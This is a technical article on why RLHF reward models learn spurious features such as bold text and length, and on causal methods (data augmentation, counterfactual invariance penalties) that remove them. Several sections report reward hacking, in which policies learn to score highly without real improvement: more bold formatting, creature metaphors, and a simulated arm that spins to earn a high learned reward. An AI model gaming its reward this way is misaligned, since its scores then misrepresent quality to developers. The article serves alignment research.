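# Training reward models to ignore irrelevant features: causal data augmentation and invariance penalties

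## Reward models and the irrelevant features they learn

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to track how good the answer is. Developers of language models need one because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. The common method, described in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), is to copy a language model, give the copy a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to predict those preferences.

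Besides quality, a reward model can learn to reward anything that accompanied the preferred answers in its training data, such as greater length, bulleted lists or a cheerful opening. A *spurious feature* is one that predicts the preference label in the training data but should not affect the score. One family of training methods tries to remove the influence of such features, starting from an explicit causal account of what should drive a preference. Some of these methods change the data. In *RRM* (for "robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add training examples that pair a prompt with an answer to a different prompt. Others add a penalty to the training loss. They aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that the score stays the same when only the spurious feature changes.

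### From preferences to scores

The training data consists of preference pairs. A labeller, who may be a person or another language model, sees a prompt $x$ with two answers and picks one, and the pair records a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Most reward models turn these choices into scores through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the gap between the two scores:

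$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

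The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score would therefore leave the predictions unchanged. Strictly speaking, this means that scores of answers to different prompts are not comparable.

A pairwise model takes the prompt and both answers as one input and outputs "A" or "B", and the probability of "A" serves as the preference probability. This is more flexible than the Bradley-Terry form, which is a special case of it, but it can't score an answer on its own. Liu and colleagues use a pairwise model and randomly swap the order of the answers during training so that position carries no information.

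In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the language model, called the *policy*, to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Developers often produce these pairs by having a reward model rank the policy's own answers. Training of this sort is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

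### Why a shortcut lowers the loss

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on which answer the labeller chose, not on why. In a simple example from Liu and colleagues, the chosen answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, so a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This shortcut also lowers the loss. If a model ignores the prompt and only adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the longer answer's score, its average loss is lowest when $\sigma(b) = 0.8$, or $b = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

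Real skews are mostly smaller than that, but relevant features also offer less accuracy on real data. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on some older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another. Chance is 50%, so a shortcut that scores a few points above chance captures a sizeable part of the 10 to 20 points available on such data.

Bold text is a convenient example because it is easy to count and remove. In Markdown, the plain-text markup that chatbots write, a pair of asterisks on either side of a phrase makes it bold, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold by counting these pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers with bold text, removed the bold, and had several preference models compare the two versions in 200 pairs. A model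 indifferent to bold would prefer the bold version about 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it 89.5% of the time, and two open reward models, FsfairX and ArmoRM, preferred it 95.5% and 98% of the time. Other researchers had already retrained FsfairX to remove several known biases. Their version still preferred bold 77.5% of the time, and its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

A reward model can learn to favor bold text from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs and removed every pair containing bold text. A reward model trained on the rest scored the bold answer higher in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, only about two standard errors above 50%. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had bold text and the rejected answer was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.35% of the data, the model scored the bold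 answer higher 66% of the time. At 0.7%, or roughly 500 pairs, it did so 88% of the time.

The data cannot show whether bold text should count. Human labellers in the datasets Zhang and colleagues examined also preferred it, though less strongly than GPT-4 did, and a few bold words may well help a reader. Length raises the same difficulty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, two ways of weakening the link between score and length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

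### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A reward model's mild preference for bold text matters mostly because people train policies to maximise the model's score, rather than only using it to grade answers. This can lead to *reward hacking*, where the policy's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. According to Zhang and colleagues, this happens because a policy can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content.

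A short calculation shows the scale of the effect. PPO's usual objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose bold text adds 0.3 to the score whatever the answer's quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bold answer is then preferred to an equally good plain one 57% of the time, a hardly noticeable bias. But optimizing a policy against this reward with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of a bold answer by $e^{3}$, or about 20. If 10% of the policy's answers used bold text before training, 69% would at the optimum. Real training stops short of this optimum, but it still makes bold text more frequent.

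Zhang and colleagues found that DPO increased the share of answers with bold text and lists, even with the reward model trained without any bold examples. PPO and an online form of DPO, in which the reward model keeps labelling new answers from the current policy, increased it more. After one round on 20,000 pairs, online DPO was about as biased as ordinary DPO after 60,000 pairs.

A reward model can predict held-out preferences accurately and still lead to a bad policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient. The learned reward predicted 97.6% of unseen preferences correctly, but a policy trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached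 from in front of the face, so the model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, and gave an even higher reward when the spoon was behind the patient's head. In a second task, scratching an itch, test accuracy was 92.8% and the success rate was 1.3%. The test pairs did not reveal the problem because they came from the same source as the training pairs, and optimisation moved the policies into situations that this data hardly covered.

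*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) investigates why OpenAI's models kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without the personality prompt, probably in part because the models were later trained on their own outputs. OpenAI does not say that the signal came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, so the case documents the hacking of a learned style reward but does not show that the bias originated in preference pairs.

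### Causal terms, with bold text as the example

The problem in all these cases is a feature that correlates with good answers but doesn't make them good. Statisticians and epidemiologists have terms for this distinction.

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose nodes are variables. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B or its probability. In the bold-text example, the nodes might be the model that wrote the answer, the answer's accuracy, its bold text, and the preference label. Accuracy has an arrow to the label, and bold text may have one too.

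An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. For example, someone could add bold text to randomly picked answers, good and bad alike, and then collect labels. Merely noticing that bold answers win more often is not an intervention, and those answers may differ from the plain ones in other ways.

A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in one particular case, such as whether a labeller would still have chosen an answer if it had contained no bold text but had otherwise been the same. As Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in their glossary *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, nobody can observe both outcomes for an individual, because one person cannot be both exposed and unexposed under the same circumstances. With a reward model, one can score both versions of an answer, provided one can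 produce the second version without altering anything else. Deleting the asterisks is enough to remove bold text, but it is much harder to say what the second version should be when the feature is length or a flattering tone.

*Confounding* arises when two variables share a cause. If stronger language models use more bold text and also make fewer mistakes, bold answers will win more often even among labellers who do not care about bold. Labellers can also cause confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who write their own prompts and judge the answers. These experts ask about niche topics, which leads to answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than lay users do.

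*Selection* occurs when a case's presence in the data depends on the variables under study. It distorts correlations through a *collider*, a variable with arrows coming in from two others. Suppose accuracy and bold text both raise an answer's rating, and a developer keeps only highly rated answers. A kept answer without bold text was probably rated highly for its accuracy, so bold text and accuracy are negatively correlated among the kept answers even if they were unrelated before. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) gives a real example from early COVID-19 data, which overrepresented severe cases and healthcare workers because both groups got tested. In those data, working in healthcare seemed to protect against severe illness.

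*d-separation* is the rule for determining from a graph which variables should be independent. It applies to every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. On a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), holding B fixed blocks the path. On a collider (A → B ← C), the path is already blocked, and holding B or any of its effects fixed opens it. If holding some set of variables fixed leaves every path blocked, the two variables are d-separated, and the graph implies that they are independent given that set.

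If the example's graph has no arrow from bold text to the label, the only path between them is bold ← writer → accuracy → label, and holding accuracy fixed blocks it. So among equally accurate answers, bold ones should win no more often than plain ones. If they do, the graph is missing an arrow. Liu and colleagues derive their extra training examples from two statements of this form.

### The benchmarks

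RewardBench, a benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Its prompts are divided into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning sections, and random guessing would score 50%. ArmoRM led its table of open models with 89.0, even though it preferred bold text 98% of the time. It could do both because RewardBench hardly tests for bold. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs in which only one answer has bold text make up less than 2% of each section.

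*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench items in 28 ways that should preserve the meaning or the ranking, and measures how far a reward model's accuracy drops. One alteration exposed a spurious feature in RewardBench: every correct mathematics answer put its result in a box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

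*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the original benchmark, offers four answers for most prompts, so guessing earns 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. It also checks whether a model gives equally correct answers similar scores. Malik and colleagues warn against choosing a reward model for RLHF by its top score alone, because results can be much worse when the reward model and policy come from different base models. Newer test sets target style directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from human votes, keeping pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much Markdown.

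Length-controlled AlpacaEval-2 grades the finished policy by estimating how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge would prefer its answers to a baseline model's, on 805 instructions, if both had the same length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the correction, which fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, and then sets the length difference to zero. Before the correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was prompted to be brief or detailed. Afterwards it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the regression has no term for formatting, so a policy that has learned to add bold text keeps whatever advantage this gives it with the judge.

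## Which features cause a preference, and when data can tell

The causal graphs behind these methods differ, so one method may remove a feature that another would keep.

Liu and colleagues divide features by whether they depend on the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, which rewrites answers to change one quality at a time. The paper assumes that the true reward depends only on *causal attributes* such as factual accuracy. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues penalise differences in score distribution between groups of answers, and their causal graph allows for biased labellers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the features of a text as treatments, as in a medical trial, and also account for the aims of the person judging it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling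 in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which splits the reward model's internal representation in two. The paper's causal graph describes the reward model rather than the labeller.

| Graph | Outcome | What should drive it | Where the trouble enters | How features get sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | label $C$ | contextual signal $S$, which depends on the prompt and both answers | possible arrow to $C$ from the artifact $A$, which depends on the answers alone | fixed rule: anything readable without the prompt is an artifact |
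| Srivastava and colleagues | true reward $R^*$ | causal attributes $C(A)$ and the prompt | spurious attributes correlate with causal ones but have no arrow to $R^*$ | a language model lists the causal attributes |
| Wang and colleagues | label $L$ | true reward $R$ | direct arrow from the spurious factor $Z$ to $L$ | the developer names $Z$ |
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | label $L$ | latent features $Z$ of prompt and answer | the user's aims $C$ affect both the prompts and the rewards | any feature that affects the user's reward is causal |
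| Yang and colleagues | learned score $r$ | causal factors $z^c$ | arrow from non-causal factors $z^{nc}$ to $r$ | training sorts them, mainly by what predicts the labels |

A reader can judge spelling without seeing the prompt, so correct spelling is an artifact under Liu and colleagues' rule, although most people would want a reward model to favor it. In Crome, it counts as a causal feature if the language model happens to list it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar class style and length, like factual correctness, as treatments whose effect on the user one can try to estimate. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, word count is an artifact, but whether an answer keeps to the hundred words the prompt asked for is part of the contextual signal, because it depends on the prompt.

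### What "spurious" can mean

Sometimes a feature the labellers don't care about predicts their choices only because of which examples the dataset contains. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, imagine a person teaching a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the person's choices fit a preference for size and a preference for red equally well.

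In other cases the labellers do like the feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a public collection of training data for reward models. When only one answer used list-style formatting, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Because these figures alone can't show whether the feature caused the choice, the researchers had a language model write pairs that differed mainly in one feature, then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The correlation between formatting and human choice was much higher on these pairs than in the training data, while the correlation for jargon was lower. People apparently do like lists, whereas the jargon in the chosen answers probably just appeared alongside something else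 they preferred.

Reward models trained on Skywork had learned both. Their preferences differed from the human majority's on about 15% of the formatting pairs but on more than half of the jargon pairs. Across the study's five features (formatting, jargon, length, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Some of the gap may come from the test itself, since human judges notice a feature more easily when it is isolated.

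A feature can also matter for some prompts and not others, or matter in opposite directions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which has a higher optimum for a summary than for a story. With invented numbers, and $z$ for conciseness on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward might be

$$r = \begin{cases} -(z-0.8)^2 & \text{for a summary} \\ -(z-0.3)^2 & \text{for a story} \end{cases}$$

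Raising conciseness from 0.5 to 0.7 then improves a summary by 0.08 and makes a story worse by 0.12. A model that learns a single effect of conciseness for all prompts will be wrong about one of them, and a model that ignores conciseness will be wrong about both.

Length is hard to classify as spurious or relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. Length often doesn't meet this definition, because a longer answer can be more comprehensive, but length also goes along with hedging and flattery. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore tests only whether verbosity leads a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer. It uses mathematics questions, where both short and long answers can be correct. An older model, DeBERTa, rewarded verbosity in this test, while state-of-the-art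 models could overcorrect and penalise it.

### Who decides

Data can show whether labellers like lists, but not whether a reward model should reward them. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues leave that decision to the analyst in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which presents the theory Wang and colleagues build on. In one of their examples, an enthusiastic customer writes a longer and more detailed product review, which other customers find more helpful. Enthusiasm then has a real effect on helpfulness through the added detail, and whether a model may use it depends on the model's purpose. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true.

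Some methods try to rely less on judgement. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the relation between causal attributes and reward is stable, so it would hold with other labellers or other answer-writing models, while spurious correlations might not. But a taste that all labellers share is also stable, so it would count as causal by this criterion alone. CausalRM has a similar difficulty because it trains its causal component to predict the labels, and that component is likely to pick up anything the labellers really like. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) state in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that if every annotator responds to a spurious factor, nothing distinguishes it from a causal one.

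### Two explanations that fit the same labels

Suppose a developer has decided that an artifact should not count, and wants to know whether it influenced the labels. Liu and colleagues show that the data may not contain the answer. They compare two hypotheses. Under $\mathcal{H}_0$ the graph has no arrow from the artifact $A$ to the label $C$, and under $\mathcal{H}_1$ it has one. Their Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary reward-model training cannot always distinguish the two, and they prove it with an example. Leaving out a random error term, let the probability that the labeller picks the first answer be

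$$P(C=1) = \sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha)$$

If $\beta_a = 0$, the artifact has no influence. Now suppose that $A$ and $S$ are perfectly correlated, so that $A = \beta_{as} S + \alpha_a$ for some positive $\beta_{as}$. Then

$$\sigma(\beta_s S + \alpha) = \sigma\big((\beta_s - \beta_{as})S + A + (\alpha - \alpha_a)\big)$$

The artifact has a coefficient of 0 on the left and 1 on the right, yet both sides give the same probability for every pair in the data.

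For example, suppose the contextual signal $S$ and the artifact $A$ are related by $A = 2S + 1$, and the labels really follow $\sigma(3S)$. The formulas $\sigma(S + A - 1)$ and $\sigma(1.5A - 1.5)$ fit equally well, even though the last one ignores $S$. All three give the same probability whenever $A = 2S + 1$, so a held-out test set with the same correlation can't distinguish them. For a pair with $S = 0$ and $A = 1$, they all give 0.5. If someone changes only the artifact, raising $A$ to 3 while $S$ stays at 0, the true probability is still 0.5, but the other two formulas give 0.88 and 0.95.

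The proposition covers the limiting case of perfect correlation, which conflicts with Liu and colleagues' assumption of *faithfulness*, that every independence in the data follows from their graph. In the example, $S$ adds no information about the label once $A$ is known, although the graph has an arrow from $S$ to the label. With a weaker correlation, some pairs would favour one hypothesis over the other. To use those pairs, a developer would still have to measure $S$ and $A$, which are both unobserved summaries of text.

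Hwang and colleagues tested the perfectly correlated case in a simulation where a robot arm handles one of two cubes. The preferred behaviour always involves the larger cube, and within each task the larger cube always has the same colour. For a picking task, a standard reward model predicted 98% of preferences correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. For a pushing task, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.7%, although size and colour were just as perfectly correlated. Accuracy also depended on the form of the input. In a pulling task, accuracy after the swap was 86.7% for a model that received the simulator's state and 5.3% for one that received camera images, so the second model relied almost entirely on colour. When the labels fit more than one explanation, the model still learns one, probably the one that its inputs make easiest to learn.

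Models trained without reasons for the preferences improved only marginally when the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000. Hwang and colleagues' method attaches a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger", and trains the model to predict the preference from the part of its representation that lines up with the text of the reason. On the picking task with swapped colours, a comparable model without reasons was 60% accurate, while this method reached 82%, and 91.3% with 2,000 comparisons. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, its accuracy was still 78.3%. The reasons came from a template and were always correct, whereas human explanations would sometimes be wrong.

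### Conditions for learning effects from preferences

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which preference data do reveal causes. Let $L(x;y,y')$ be the choice that a labeller would make on seeing prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $y'$, with 1 for preferring $y$ and 0 for preferring $y'$. Such a *potential outcome* exists for every prompt and pair of answers, but the dataset contains only the labeller's choice $L$ on the texts $(X,Y,Y')$ that they actually saw. Three conditions link the two:

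- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the choice that the labeller would make on those texts, $L = L(X;Y,Y')$.
- *Unconfoundedness*: which texts a labeller sees is unrelated to what that labeller would prefer, $L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y')$.
- *Positivity*: every combination of texts has some chance of appearing, $0 < P(X=x, Y=y, Y'=y') < 1$.

If they hold, the average label in the data equals the average choice that the whole population of labellers would make:

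$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y']$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this also fixes the difference in reward between the two answers.

Positivity is hopeless for raw text, since almost every possible answer is missing from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore move the requirement to features. They assume *latent sufficiency*, which means that a text affects the reward only through a limited set of features: some of the prompt, $Z^X$, and some of the answer in the light of the prompt, $Z^T$. It is then enough that every combination of features can occur, a condition they call *latent positivity*:

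$$0 < P(Z^X = z^X,\; Z^T = z^T,\; Z'^T = z'^T) < 1$$

A model can predict the preference between two unseen answers if the data contain other pairs with the same features. The perfectly correlated artifact violates this condition because a high $S$ never occurs with a low $A$. Completeness and brevity are a milder example, since few answers are both complete and short.

The features also have to be known. In practice a reward model must learn them from the text, and it can include a spurious feature or leave out a real one. Even if the conditions hold and the model learns the right features, the conditions only identify what labellers prefer, not what should count.

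### Correlated but not identical

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so in principle enough data would separate them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how well a realistic amount of data does this. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated from 0 to 5 on qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preference labels from a known reward, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. They trained reward models on only the texts and labels, then tested them on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

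The same paper gives a short argument for why correlation between two qualities should make their relative weights harder to learn. An answer that is better on both qualities wins whatever the weights are, so only pairs in which each answer is better on one quality provide information about the weights. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which falls as $\rho$ rises.

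| Training correlation | Share of informative pairs (by the formula) | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Ordinary test accuracy falls by less than two points from the top row to the bottom one, while accuracy on the disagreeing pairs falls by almost seven. The disagreeing pairs are harder even without any correlation, probably because an advantage on one quality partly cancels a disadvantage on the other. Truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback, so an ordinary training set is already close to the third row. The experiment used synthetic labels and a small network on top of a frozen language model, so the exact figures may not carry over to full-scale reward models. Both qualities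 here are legitimate reasons to prefer a response, but a reward model that can't weigh them against each other from correlated data will have the same trouble with a response's accuracy and its length.

Tien and colleagues studied the problem, which they call *causal confusion*, using features that did not affect the true reward. In their graph, these nuisance features correlate with the causal ones, for instance because they share a cause. Besides the feeding and scratching tasks, they used Reacher, where a simulated arm must touch a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the movement, but the reward model also received the joint angles and velocities. After training on 52,326 comparisons, it correctly predicted 96.6% of the test preferences. The policy trained on this learned reward folded its arm and spun very fast. It reached the target 10%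 of the time, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward, but the learned reward still gave the spinning policy a much higher score than the other policy.

Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed all the nuisance features, and it worsened almost in proportion to the number they left in. Removing them all also raised test accuracy slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence that the features were irrelevant, but too little for the model to learn to ignore them.

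### When the labeller's aims decide the prompt

Correlations can also arise between the texts and the people who judge them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with HH-RLHF, a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Its labellers judged answers to requests for assistance by helpfulness and answers to attempts to elicit harmful behaviour by harmlessness, so the labeller's aim always matches the type of prompt. Other researchers had added synthetic labels based on the opposite aim for each type of prompt. These let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often aim and prompt type matched, from 50%, where they are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

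They trained three models on 30,000 pairs and gave each model the labeller's aim. The base model takes the aim as one more input. The multihead model computes one shared representation of the text and passes it to a separate scoring layer for each aim. The adversarial model also has a penalty that discourages the shared representation from revealing the aim, so that it can't simply encode the type of prompt. The table gives the three models' accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a harmful request judged by helpfulness.

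| Alignment of aim and prompt type | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial design helps as long as the training data include some mismatched pairs. At 100% alignment they include none, and the order reverses, with the adversarial model the worst of the three on mismatched pairs. It is still the best on matched pairs, at 68.4% against 64.1% for the base model. Knowing the labeller's aim does not help either, because one type of prompt never occurs for each aim, which violates positivity. The first 3,000 mismatched pairs, at 90% alignment, raise the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, and the next 12,000 add only 4.8. Real datasets rarely record the labeller's aim, so developers usually could not apply the adversarial penalty.

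### Changing the data or adding assumptions

More data of the same kind reduces the error from imperfect correlation only slowly, and it cannot supply combinations of features that never occur. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should change how they collect preferences. Developers could assign prompts to labellers at random, which removes the link between a labeller's aims and the texts. They could also generate two answers that differ in only one feature and ask people to choose, or ask labellers for their reasons. All of these methods take labelling time, and the paired answers require a language model that can change one feature without changing the others.

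A cheaper option is to construct new examples and label them by a rule, which takes the place of the missing evidence. Liu and colleagues do this by pairing prompts with answers written for other prompts, and Crome does it with rewritten answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that Liu and colleagues' guarantee that the artifact loses its influence holds only if their graph is right, faithfulness holds, and an answer written for another prompt really deserves to lose.

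Assumptions can also take the place of new examples. Ng and colleagues prove that the non-spurious features can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, if the developer can measure a stand-in for the spurious one, such as length, that affects the spurious features strongly enough. They count features as non-spurious only if they are statistically independent of the stand-in, so thoroughness would be lost along with length wherever the two are correlated. A second theorem relies on differences between labellers instead of a stand-in. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a linear function of the features, that all labellers respond to every legitimate feature, and that no spurious feature influences all of them. Wang and colleagues also require the developer to name the spurious factor, but they do not try to recover the remaining features. They use the graph to derive a statistical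 pattern that an invariant reward model's scores must show, and penalise departures from it during training.

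## Counterfactual invariance and the traces it leaves in data

The statistical pattern comes from a theory that Veitch and colleagues developed for models that read one text and predict one label, such as whether a product review is helpful. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the label, $f$ the predictor, and $Z$ a feature that should not influence the prediction. $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and all else had been equal. The predictor is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

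$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

apart from exceptions with probability zero. If $f$ is a reward model and $Z$ is bold text, the bold version $X(1)$ and the plain version $X(0)$ must get the same score for every answer. A model that overrates some bold answers and underrates others is not invariant, even if its errors average out to zero.

A dataset usually contains only one version of each text, so we can't check directly whether a predictor is invariant. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a consequence of invariance that appears in data where each text has a label and a measured value of $Z$. They found that an invariant predictor's outputs must be statistically independent of $Z$, either across all texts or among texts with the same label, depending on the causal graph.

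### Three parts of a text

The theory divides a text into parts according to how each relates to $Y$ and $Z$. Suppose $Y$ is whether readers find a product review helpful and $Z$ is the writer's enthusiasm.

- $X_Z^\perp$ is the part that $Z$ does not influence, though it may influence the label. An example is a remark that the shoes run small, if any customer would have made it.
- $X_Y^\perp$ is the part that does not influence the label, though $Z$ may influence it. Exclamation marks could belong here.
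- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is influenced by $Z$ and in turn influences the label, like the extra detail that an enthusiastic customer adds.

We don't need to sort actual sentences into these parts. Veitch and colleagues prove that if $Z$ takes discrete values, a predictor is invariant exactly when its output depends only on $X_Z^\perp$. Any independence between $Z$ and $X_Z^\perp$ therefore also holds between $Z$ and the output of every invariant predictor.

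In this example the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading it. In *anti-causal* data the label comes first and shapes the text, as when a critic decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. Preference data is causal, since the labeller reads the answers before choosing.

$Z$ and $Y$ can also be associated for reasons outside the text. One is confounding. For example, book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also click "helpful" more readily. The other is selection, which occurs if a film dataset includes only titles with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films get that many.

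### Which independence to expect

Veitch and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 covers three cases, and each follows from checking the paths between $Z$ and $X_Z^\perp$ for d-separation.

In the book example, the text causes the label and the product type confounds enthusiasm with votes. One path from enthusiasm to substance ($X_Z^\perp$) is enthusiasm ← product type → votes ← substance. Another is enthusiasm → added detail → votes ← substance. Votes are a collider on both paths, which blocks them. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy *marginal independence*, $f(X) \perp Z$, which means its outputs have the same distribution for enthusiastic and unenthusiastic reviews.

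Comparing only reviews with the same label would be a mistake here, because it conditions on a collider. Book readers vote more generously, so a book review can be rated helpful with less substance than a clothing review needs. Since book reviews are also more enthusiastic in this example, the enthusiastic reviews among those rated helpful will tend to have less substance, and a predictor that measured only substance would fail the test.

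Anti-causal data require *conditional independence*, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. Suppose fans of romantic comedies rate all films generously. This creates the path genre ← audience → rating → verdict, where the verdict is the part of the review that genre does not influence. The path has no collider, so genre and verdict are correlated across all reviews, but holding the rating fixed blocks the path.

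The third case is causal-direction data with selection but no confounding. Suppose labellers approve or reject single answers, and the chance that a developer keeps an answer depends on both the label and the formatting:

accuracy → label → kept ← bold

The dataset contains only kept answers, so the collider is held fixed and the path is open. For example, a developer might start with 1,000 bold and 1,000 plain answers, half of each accurate. Labellers ignore formatting and approve 80% of the accurate answers and 20% of the inaccurate ones. The developer then keeps every approved bold answer and every rejected plain one, but only a quarter of the others. The table shows how many of the kept answers are accurate.

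| | Approved | Rejected | All kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 400 of 500 (80%) | 25 of 125 (20%) | 425 of 625 (68%) |
| Plain | 100 of 125 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 625 (32%) |

A scorer that gave 1 to accurate answers and 0 to the rest would be invariant to bold text. Its average score would still be 0.68 for bold answers and 0.32 for plain ones, so a penalty for violating marginal independence would push it away from the right solution. Within each label (accurate or inaccurate), bold and plain answers would have the same average score.

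Conditional independence needs one more assumption in this case. Conditioning on the label would open any path from $Z$ through $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ to the label, because the label is a collider on that path. Veitch and colleagues therefore require the association to be *purely spurious*, $Y \perp X \mid X_Z^\perp, Z$, meaning that once $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label.

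### When neither independence fits

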